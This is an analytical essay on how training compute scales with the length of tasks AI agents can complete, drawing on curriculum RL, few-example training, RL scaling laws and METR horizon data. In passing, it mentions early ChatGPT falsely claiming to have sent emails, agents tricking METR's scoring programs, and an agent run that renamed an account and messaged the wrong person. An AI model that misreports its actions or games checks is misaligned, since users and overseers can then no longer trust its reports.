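A curriculum orders training from easy tasks to hard ones. *Elastic Horizon* cites the OpenAI experiment to support a version that sets the length of attempts according to the agent's current competence. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested the idea on language models by joining school mathematics problems into chains. In one chain, the model works out what a babysitter earned. Ten times that sum becomes the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the money still needed for the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right.

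The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. In three other runs with equal compute, this accuracy rose only to 3.9% after training on single problems alone, fell to 1.5% after training on chains of five alone, and fell to zero after training on a random mixture of lengths.

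Accuracy on chains of four and five problems nearly tripled, but the length of chain that the model completed half the time grew by only roughly 40%, far less than tenfold. It rose from about 1.7 problems to 2.4, estimated by straight-line interpolation between the reported scores.

The model also did worse on chains than the simple compounding formula predicts. Before this training, it solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues infer that chains require skills of their own, such as keeping track of earlier results. They represent these skills with a second factor, which multiplies single-problem accuracy at each additional step. For the second problem in a pair, the scores imply that this factor rose from 0.51 to 0.79 over the full curriculum. Accuracy on single problems rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of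 the improvement came from learning to work in sequence.

The scores after each stage also show how much of that ability carried over from one length to the next.

| Chain length | Original model | After training on shorter chains only | After training at this length too | Share of the gain from shorter chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 56.2% | 21% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 48% |
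| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.2% | 77% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 91% |

The last column, calculated here from the reported scores, gives some support to the generalisation view. Training on shorter chains had already supplied nearly all of the gain before the model trained on chains of five. But the test sets seem to contain only a few hundred chains each, so the last stage may have added only two or three correct answers. The model still failed nine out of ten chains of five, and more training at that length might have helped.

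The skill also transferred to other kinds of problem. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, average accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from one or two correct answers out of 30 to about three. RL on single problems raised it to 6.9%. On a propositional logic test, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas RL on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on tests with very long texts rose by about three percentage points, and performance on geometry got slightly worse.

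Motwani and colleagues also tested chains of six, seven and eight problems, which the model had never practised. The trained model solved 2% to 4% of them in a single attempt, compared with under 1% for the original model. It also solved more than the original when both had 128 attempts at each chain, which the researchers take as proof that RL taught it a new ability. But the original model may already have been able to solve these chains, just too rarely for 128 attempts to show it.

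### The claimed exponential saving

The theory behind *h1* explains why training at full length failed. As in the corridor described earlier, successes become exponentially rarer as the chain gets longer. The learning signal in a batch is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate, so the batch has to grow exponentially with the length of the chain to keep the same signal.

With a curriculum, the model moves to the next step only after it is reliable at the previous ones, so a good share of attempts always reach the step it is learning. To complete the chain of *H* steps half the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.69/*H* per step. Near that level of reliability, failures at the new step are rare, so the batch size must grow in proportion to *H* to include enough of them. The number of attempts then grows as a power of *H* instead of exponentially.

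Total compute can still rise as *H*³ if each of the *H* stages takes a fixed number of updates, with batches proportional to *H* and attempts that grow up to length *H*. A chain ten times longer would then take about a thousand times as much compute, far more than under the tenfold rule.

The proof, however, assumes that every extra step needs its own skill, stored in its own parameters, and that practice on shorter chains can't improve that skill. This rules out the transfer that the generalisation view relies on and that the table above seems to show. If a model that has learned chains of 50 can already complete chains of 100, a developer can skip the last 50 stages. A compute multiplier near one depends on that kind of transfer, though the exponential saving does not.

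A further experiment in *h1* tested whether models can be trained with few long examples. The researchers kept the total number of chains the same, but made most of them short in some runs, and continued each stage until accuracy stopped rising. A moderate shortage of long chains hardly lowered the final accuracy, but training took more tokens in total. In this case a developer saves scarce data by using more compute, so needing fewer long examples doesn't by itself mean a lower compute multiplier. *R-Horizon* (2025) also joins existing problems into dependent chains for RL and presents this as a cheap way to obtain long tasks.

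*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) argues that shortening training tasks deprives a model of complete attempts in which it makes its own mistakes and recovers from them. It also argues that training on final results alone fails largely because developers run too few attempts per task. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure only 8% of the time, whereas a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. Larger groups therefore restore the training signal on hard tasks, but they take more compute. Either size requires over 100 attempts for each group with both outcomes, and roughly ten times as many if the success rate falls tenfold.

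### Training short and testing long

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines horizon generalisation as success at distant goals after training on nearby ones, and proves that agents with this property can exist. Kim, Cho and colleagues found it in their language models, particularly those trained with shortened horizons. According to WisPaper, models trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. The extra length took no additional training, so the compute multiplier was effectively one over this range. The range is small, though, since 45 is only 50% more than 30. The models also struggled with puzzles that needed a solving technique they had not been trained on. According to labindex, when the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training, the model eventually collapsed.

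Agents trained by imitation have done less well. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned four-step workflows perfectly from worked examples, but then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. Its own earlier errors were not the only cause. Even when given a correct history before each decision, it chose the right next action only 69% of the time at eight steps and 50% at sixteen.

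Training directly on longer workflows improved the result. The researchers used 800 example actions at each length, which made 200 workflows of four steps but only 50 of sixteen. The generalisation view would require the total number of actions to stay constant like this as workflows get longer. But the researchers caution that their runs differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison of sample efficiency. Length was also not the only thing that changed, because longer workflows produced more and larger files for the agent to handle.

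Training on longer examples can also change how a model behaves. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recorded attempts of increasing length, labelled 4K to 16K. Agents trained on the shortest attempts stopped too early. Those trained on the longest persisted well on tasks that required recovery, but kept changing work that was already good enough. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 rounds of work, and the 16K agent succeeded in three, averaging 23. Eight attempts are too few to establish the size of the difference, but the longer examples clearly did not help with everything.

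The largest extension is in *Reasoning Cache*, where models that work from summaries keep improving at reasoning lengths ten times those used in training. This does not mean the tasks would take a person ten times as long, and the longer reasoning needs extra compute each time the model runs. *KLong* (2026), which is closer to real work, trained an agent to reproduce research papers under time limits that lengthened in stages. The agent also improved on four other sets of tasks, including software repair. This suggests some habits of long work carry over between subjects, but the paper compares whole systems, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the length of the training tasks.

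### From puzzles to a week of work

The experiments that control length most carefully are also the least like a job.

| Study | What became longer | Starting model | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* | Reach of credit, 1 to 256 steps | Untrained | More steps needed, but less than in proportion |
| Park and colleagues | Lock, 256 to 4,096 positions | Untrained | One-step learning got worse, longer updates helped |
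| Kim and colleagues | Number of actions in puzzles and web tasks | Pre-trained | Instability, reduced by shortening the horizon |
| Motwani and colleagues | Chain, 1 to 5 problems | Pre-trained | Little learning at full length, clear gains with a curriculum |

The digit task and the puzzles are the best evidence that length itself increases the compute needed for training, because the skill required at each step stays the same. Of the two, only the digit task yields a formula for the increase. *h1* is the best evidence for curricula, since its comparison runs used the same compute. But it does not isolate length, because its longer chains also require better record-keeping. None of these experiments varied the amount of pre-training to test whether more of it lowers the multiplier.

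Real work is harder than the puzzles in that a week-long software project brings up problems that an hour-long one does not. The Sudoku models struggled with new techniques, and many failures in METR's tests came from particular tasks that an agent could never do. A compute multiplier measured at fixed difficulty leaves out the training needed to learn new skills.

Real work is easier in another respect, because people can fix some mistakes later. A programmer, for example, can run tests and repair an error made the day before. In a chain of school maths problems, one wrong number makes the final answer wrong, and in the combination lock, a wrong move returns the agent to the start.

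The number of steps is also a poor guide to how demanding a task is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a 22-minute run in which only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside its workspace. Those two actions renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps in a task from how much text the model can read at once and from whether the system keeps information between sessions. A Sudoku board shows everything the agent needs for the next move, but a programmer may need to know on Friday why a colleague rejected a design on Monday. A model could be excellent at long puzzles without having learned to write down that kind of information.

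To measure the multiplier for such work, researchers would have to train the same pre-trained model to the same success rate on projects of two lengths and count all the compute. *h1* gave every stage the same number of training steps, and final accuracy was 58.5% on pairs of problems and 9.8% on chains of five. Its longest training chain was five times as long as its shortest, while a working week is 40 times as long as an hour.

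## Experiments on how few examples a pre-trained model needs

If pre-training has already taught a model most of what long tasks require, a few examples should be enough to bring it out. In their 2024 interview, Patel asked Schulman for the most convincing case of such generalisation he had seen. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, though they could do neither. His team added roughly 30 examples to the other training data in which the model explained that it lacked an ability. The model then did the same for all sorts of abilities that the examples did not mention.

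He gave two similar cases. When developers fine-tuned an assistant only on English, it also behaved well in Spanish, though it sometimes replied in the wrong language. When they fine-tuned only on text, the model still did something reasonable with images.

Schulman gave these results from memory and was unsure of the exact number of examples. The model also already had the skills involved. It had read Spanish in pre-training, so fine-tuning only had to teach it how an assistant behaves. Schulman expected something similar to help with long tasks. A large and varied dataset contains a few cases of someone getting back on track after a mistake, and a strong model might learn from them how to recover. His examples don't test this, since a model needs only one message to admit that it can't send email.

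### RL on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. With the best problem, its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. The model's average score over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

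Another problem that worked almost as well asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. The model could nearly solve it before any training. It usually got every step right up to the last, the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of its attempts ended with 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. (The official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.)

Training on one problem still took many episodes. The program filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and made eight attempts at each, so each training step used 1,024 episodes. The run on the sail problem reached its best MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million episodes. The run on 1,209 problems reached its best after 1,160 steps, or about 1.2 million. Training on one problem saves the effort of collecting more, but it doesn't save compute or lower the compute multiplier, because RL compute depends on the number of episodes.

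Some of the gain came quickly. When trained on a number theory problem, the model reached 64% on MATH500 within 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts. The model also kept improving on new problems long after it had mastered the one it practised. Late in training on the sail problem, its reasoning on that problem turned into gibberish in several languages with the correct working mixed in, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and mostly right.

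About 28 of the 39 points gained did not depend on information about which answers were correct. When Wang and colleagues replaced the official answer with 929725, which the model had practically no chance of giving, the model reached 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the same method with the official answer. It still reached 63.4% when they removed the reward altogether and kept only a term that encourages varied output.

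The model may have improved because it learned to present its answers properly. Before training, it sometimes repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. Wang and colleagues think that fixing such faults explains a large part of the gain in some runs, including the run on all 1,209 problems.

A more troubling explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems, or similar ones, during pre-training. Other researchers have found that some models improve even when the rewards in training are random, which suggests this kind of familiarity. The gain clearly depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different developer, improved its average only from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem and to 19.8% after training on 1,209. But this could also mean that it had fewer presentation faults to fix, because its developer had already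 trained it to follow instructions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pre-training text could not have included the written reasoning of such models. After about 10,000 updates, it did much better than GPT-4o and other models that do not reason at length. This makes it unlikely that RL was only bringing out reasoning copied from another model. However, the model may already have been familiar with the test problems, and a result that took 10,000 updates does not show that a few examples are enough.

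Training on a few examples also helped less in a model that already reasoned well. Wang and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Training on one problem raised its average score by 6.9 points and training on 16 raised it by 10.5, but the gap between using a few problems and using the full set was wider than for the other models. A single problem seems to help most when a model can already solve the test problems but often gets them wrong.

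### Seventy-eight demonstrations

A developer can also show a model how to do a task instead of scoring its attempts. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) reported that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pre-trained model into a capable assistant. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) applied the idea to agents that write software and carry out research.

Xiao and colleagues gathered 60 requests from working developers and researchers and derived another 18 from changes to public code. Four doctoral students worked through each request with GPT-5, trying again until they succeeded, and recorded everything the model wrote, every tool it used and every result. The recordings averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000. Xiao's team then trained GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, to imitate the recordings.

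Training GLM-4.5 on the 78 recordings raised its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten large tasks such as building a chat system, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 recordings of coding agents from another dataset raised it only to 47.8%, and training on 260 recordings from a third source lowered it to 29.2%. The datasets differ in subject and in how people made them, so the comparison is better evidence of the quality of the 78 recordings than of how many recordings a model needs.

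The gains on other tests were much smaller. Xiao and colleagues report that the average across a wider group of tests rose from 43.0% before training to 57.2%, but that average includes AgencyBench. Across the other seven scores, the average rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. When the model had no access to the command-line tools used in the recordings, the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. The paper's example of a user request is for a five-in-a-row board game that grows from a simple board into a strong computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks is almost identical, so some of the large gain on AgencyBench may come from practice on similar projects.

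GLM-4.5's developer had also built it for agent work, and it could already meet nearly half of AgencyBench's requirements before training on the 78 recordings. The recordings gave it about 3.3 million tokens to learn from, whereas 78 pass-or-fail episodes would have provided at most 78 bits.

Imitation requires a source that already has the skill, which for these recordings was largely GPT-5. The DeepSeek paper directly compares imitation with RL. DeepSeek trained the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. It also trained a model of the same size by distillation, which means training it to imitate a stronger model, in this case the much larger R1. The distilled model did better on all five reported measures, by between 3 and 26 points.

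Distillation appears to need little compute because the teacher has already been trained. A developer who wants the first model that can do a month of work has no such teacher and would need human demonstrations or RL. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger pre-trained models and more RL. Once one model has an ability, a few demonstrations can spread it to others with little compute, but the compute multiplier should still account for the compute that first produced it.

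### Do larger models need fewer attempts?

The few-example experiments compare different training sets for one model, but testing whether better pre-training reduces the RL a model needs requires comparing different models. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained seven Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with the same RL method and the same set of more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They ran each experiment three times.

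The share of test problems that a model got wrong, *L*, followed a power law in the amount of RL data, *D*:

log *L* = −*k* log *D* + *E*

Here *E* is a constant for each model, and *k* measures how fast the model learns. Larger models had a higher *k*, but it levelled off:

*k* = *K*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + *N*<sub>0</sub>/*N*)

*N* is the number of parameters, and *N*<sub>0</sub> is the size at which *k* reaches half its maximum. Tan and colleagues fitted the constants in two ways, from the early training of each model and from the smaller models alone. For the pre-trained models, *K*<sub>max</sub> was 0.135 or 0.163 and *N*<sub>0</sub> was 11.5 or 17 billion, depending on the fit. Those values give the following reductions in error.

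| Parameters | Reduction in errors from ten times more RL data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | about 1% |
| 7 billion | 10–11% |
| 32 billion | 20–22% |
| 72 billion | 24–26% |
| Unlimited | 27–31% |

A larger model therefore learns more from the same data, as the generalisation view requires. But most of the benefit comes before 32 billion parameters, and even in a model of unlimited size, ten times the data would remove less than a third of the errors. Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve with lower maximums. The researchers could not test models above 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models may behave differently.

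The fits for compute are similar, with *k* at about 0.12 for the 72-billion-parameter model. If a long task were a chain of such problems, *k* would take the place of γ in the earlier calculation for chains, and making the chain ten times longer by RL alone would take more than 100 million times the RL compute. That extrapolates the curve far beyond anything Tan and colleagues measured, and real tasks are not chains of competition problems. Still, on these numbers, larger models would need vast amounts of extra RL compute to become reliable on long tasks, even though they learn faster. The gain would have to come from a better starting point, which pre-training provides and *E* represents.

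Training could also reuse problems, which again reduces the number of distinct problems needed but not the number of episodes. With the total amount of training held constant, going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but going through it 100 times led to overfitting.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used far more compute, more than 400,000 hours on graphics processors in all. They fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

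*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute *C*, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply *R* rises. With *B* at 2, close to one of the paper's fits, reaching nine-tenths of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching one-tenth. After that, extra compute adds very little.

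Llama 4 Scout, with about 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling than a model with 8 billion, and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. Because Scout uses roughly twice the compute per token, it may have needed only about a twelfth as many tokens. This is the clearest sign here that a stronger starting model reduces the compute RL needs. But the two models differ in design as well as size, and the comparison leaves out pre-training compute, which counts towards the multiplier.

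Khatri and colleagues also varied the maximum episode length. When they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but later overtook the version with the lower limit. A developer who stopped training early would conclude that long episodes waste compute. Because the problems stayed the same, the experiment shows a benefit of more room for reasoning but doesn't measure how much compute longer problems need.

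Neither team tested longer tasks, so their results can't show whether a larger model saves more as tasks get longer, which it would have to do for the multiplier to be lower. Khatri and colleagues leave work with many turns and interaction to future research.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

If RL only draws out abilities that a model gained in pre-training, it may need little data, but its gains will stop once it has drawn them out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

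Models trained with RL beat the pre-trained models they came from when given one attempt at a problem, but the pre-trained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, on every mathematics test and in every model family. On one test, a pre-trained model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model choose good reasoning more often, but adds no new kinds of reasoning and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Distillation could widen that range.

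Lucky guesses could explain such a result, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the pre-trained model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems from a school set and five of the six from a competition. They also used programming tests, which a model can hardly pass by guessing.

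Some later work disputes the conclusion. In the ProRL project, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond those of the original model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim for training with a curriculum, as in *h1*. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that RL adds a few decisions that the original model would not make.

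In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The results usually matched the pattern Yue and colleagues described, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

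They also compared the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers. On one programming question, for example, the original model always compared every pair of positions, but after RL it mostly used a faster search.

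A method that doesn't appear in 16 of a model's answers may still appear in 10,000. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can raise a model's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts without adding any method, by making rare ones more common. If a model uses the only valid method once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the method ten times more common, the chance rises to 64%. So we can't tell whether an ability is new from the success rate over any practical number of attempts.

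For long tasks, whether RL teaches new skills or only draws out existing ones may matter less than it seems. A model that gets each step of a ten-step job right in a tenth of its attempts would finish the whole job once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 93%, it will finish the job about half the time, without having learned any step it could not do before. RL that only draws out existing skills could therefore let models complete much longer tasks, though they would still fail on jobs that include a step they can never do.

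### Transfer from one subject to another

RL sometimes teaches a general lesson, as the 30 examples in Schulman's story did. Wang and colleagues tested their mathematics models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Training on one geometry problem raised the score on the easier half from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects worked better.

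Tan and colleagues found almost no such benefit. Their models improved on mathematics tests they had not practised for, from school arithmetic to competitions, but hardly changed on programming and science. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles as training went on. Training on a single problem may transfer better because much of what it teaches, such as finishing with a clear answer, is useful in any subject. That would also explain why the gains come from so little data.

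Cheng and colleagues add that the result depends on the model. After the same mathematics training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks in other subjects. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming without improving everything else. Training Gemma to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model did more damage, making it worse on every kind of task outside mathematics.

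Their explanation is a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL changes how likely each strategy is on the problems practised, and those changes spread to other problems according to how similar the problems look to the model:

new weight = old weight × *r*<sub>1</sub><sup>*c*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>*c*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

The weight is how likely the model is to choose the strategy, relative to others, on a problem outside the training set. Each *r* is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on one practised problem, and each *c* measures how much that problem overlaps with the new one. If practice triples the use of a strategy and the overlap is 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new problem is multiplied by about 1.7. This helps if the strategy works on the new problem, but the model gets worse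 if none of the favoured strategies work there. The derivation assumes that training does not change which problems look similar, which is doubtful for a long RL run.

The same reasoning suggests that practice on short tasks should help with long ones when both reward the same habits. A model that learns on hour-long tasks to run the tests after every change would probably do so on week-long projects too, without any training on long episodes. But an hour-long task may also reward a model for skipping its notes and answering right away. That habit could carry over just as easily and would do harm on a week-long project.

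### Whether the skill is there to draw out

In these experiments, a small number of examples was enough when the model could already do the work at least some of the time. None of the studies shows this for work that takes a week, and their training episodes are much too short to show it. Wang and colleagues limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, Tan and colleagues to about 4,000, and Khatri and colleagues to about 32,000 in their longest runs. At the rate Ord guessed for o3, a 40-hour week of human work takes about 27 million tokens, so even the longest LIMI recording, at 152,000 tokens, corresponds to about 14 minutes.

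A developer could test whether a pre-trained model ever succeeds at week-long projects if it gets enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters, 1,024 attempts at each of 100 projects would take about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly as much as R1's first stage of RL. If all 1,024 attempts failed, RL on whole projects would have almost no successes to learn from, and the developer would have to start with shorter pieces or with demonstrations. The model might still have the individual skills but seldom do every part of a project well in one attempt.

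## How task horizons have grown against training compute

Task horizons and training compute have both grown greatly since 2023, and comparing their growth rates gives a compute multiplier for real models. This multiplier varies widely with the years chosen and with how one counts better training methods.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and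 used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, within limits on tokens and time. Staff check for attempts that tricked the scoring program. In METR's original method, each model gets its own curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *a* reflects the model's overall ability and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side equals zero. If *b* is 0.6, for example, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth in METR's chart doesn't come from the formula.

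METR times people who have never seen the code before, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. It thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long the work would take someone who knew the project. If the overestimate is the same at every length, it doesn't affect the multiplier, which depends only on growth.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR.

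| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 on the older suite was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

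METR's horizon estimates also depend on its fitting procedure and task suite. It first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite and about 3 hours on the larger one.

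The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and stronger models fail fewer of them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had few tasks left to locate the limit of its ability. Cotra adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people take on the very long ones. METR introduced its warning about figures above 16 hours when it added Mythos Preview in May 2026.

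Models have clearly passed one of the steps Patel named, from five minutes to an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months after his interview with Schulman. A 40-hour week is within the interval for Opus 4.6 but well above the ceiling, so we can't tell from the 228 tasks whether any model has reached it. A working month of 167 hours is far above the interval's upper end.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated longer horizons, of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, by converting Anthropic's internal index of model ability into task horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports this figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* but disputes what it means for real work. The conversion relies on a relationship between index scores and horizons that was fitted on shorter tasks, so it assumes without testing that the same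 relationship holds for longer ones.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

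Growth in task horizons also depends on the reliability required. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled, from 15 minutes to 27. Mythos Preview then reached about 4 hours at 80%, according to Naam, so any one model's result is weak evidence of the trend.

### Dividing the growth rates

Suppose training compute grows *c* times a year and horizons grow *h* times a year. A tenfold longer horizon then takes 1/log<sub>10</sub> *h* years, and over that time compute grows by:

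Compute multiplier = 10<sup>log *c* / log *h*</sup>

If task horizons grow eightfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 13 months. Training compute growing fivefold a year rises about sixfold in that time, so the compute multiplier for a tenfold increase in horizon is about 6.

How fast compute has grown is uncertain. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, cites an Epoch estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew 4.5 times a year. It forecasts about 3.5 times a year from then on, partly because some of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, which developers can't keep extending. Multiplying yearly growth in spending (about 2.6 times) by yearly growth in computation per dollar (1.35 times) also gives the lower figure. The table uses 3.5 and a round 5.

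| Horizon growth per year | Doubling time | Multiplier if compute grows 3.5 times a year | Multiplier if compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 6.5 months | 10 | 18 |
| 8 times | 4 months | 4 | 6 |
| 17 times | 3 months | 3 | 4 |

The slowest rate covers METR's whole series since 2019, and the fastest comes from its January 2026 figures for models released since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* gives recent growth as a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024. If the growth factor is exactly 10 a year, the multiplier equals the yearly growth in compute.

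Comparing GPT-4 directly with Opus 4.6 avoids having to choose a trend line. The task horizon grew 180-fold in the 2.9 years between them, or about 6 times a year. If training compute grew 5 times a year, it grew 8-fold for each tenfold increase in the horizon. The ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 put that multiplier at 5 and 12, so the tenfold rule fits the whole period quite well.

A single relationship between task horizons and training compute fits the two halves of the period badly. From GPT-4 to o1, horizons grew tenfold in 21 months while training compute grew about 16-fold. From o1 to Opus 4.6, horizons grew 18-fold in 14 months while compute grew about 4.5-fold. The first increase should have been the easier one, because it lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length. Something other than the total amount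 of compute must have changed, and the obvious candidate is RL on reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1.

### Counting better methods as compute

The tenfold rule assumes fixed training methods, but methods have improved every year. To allow for this, researchers use effective compute, the amount of compute that would have produced the same result with the old methods. Epoch estimates that the compute needed to reach a given next-token loss fell about threefold a year. If hardware provides 5 times as much compute each year and better methods multiply that by 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The multipliers for the three rates of horizon growth then rise from 18, 6 and 4 to about 130, 20 and 9.

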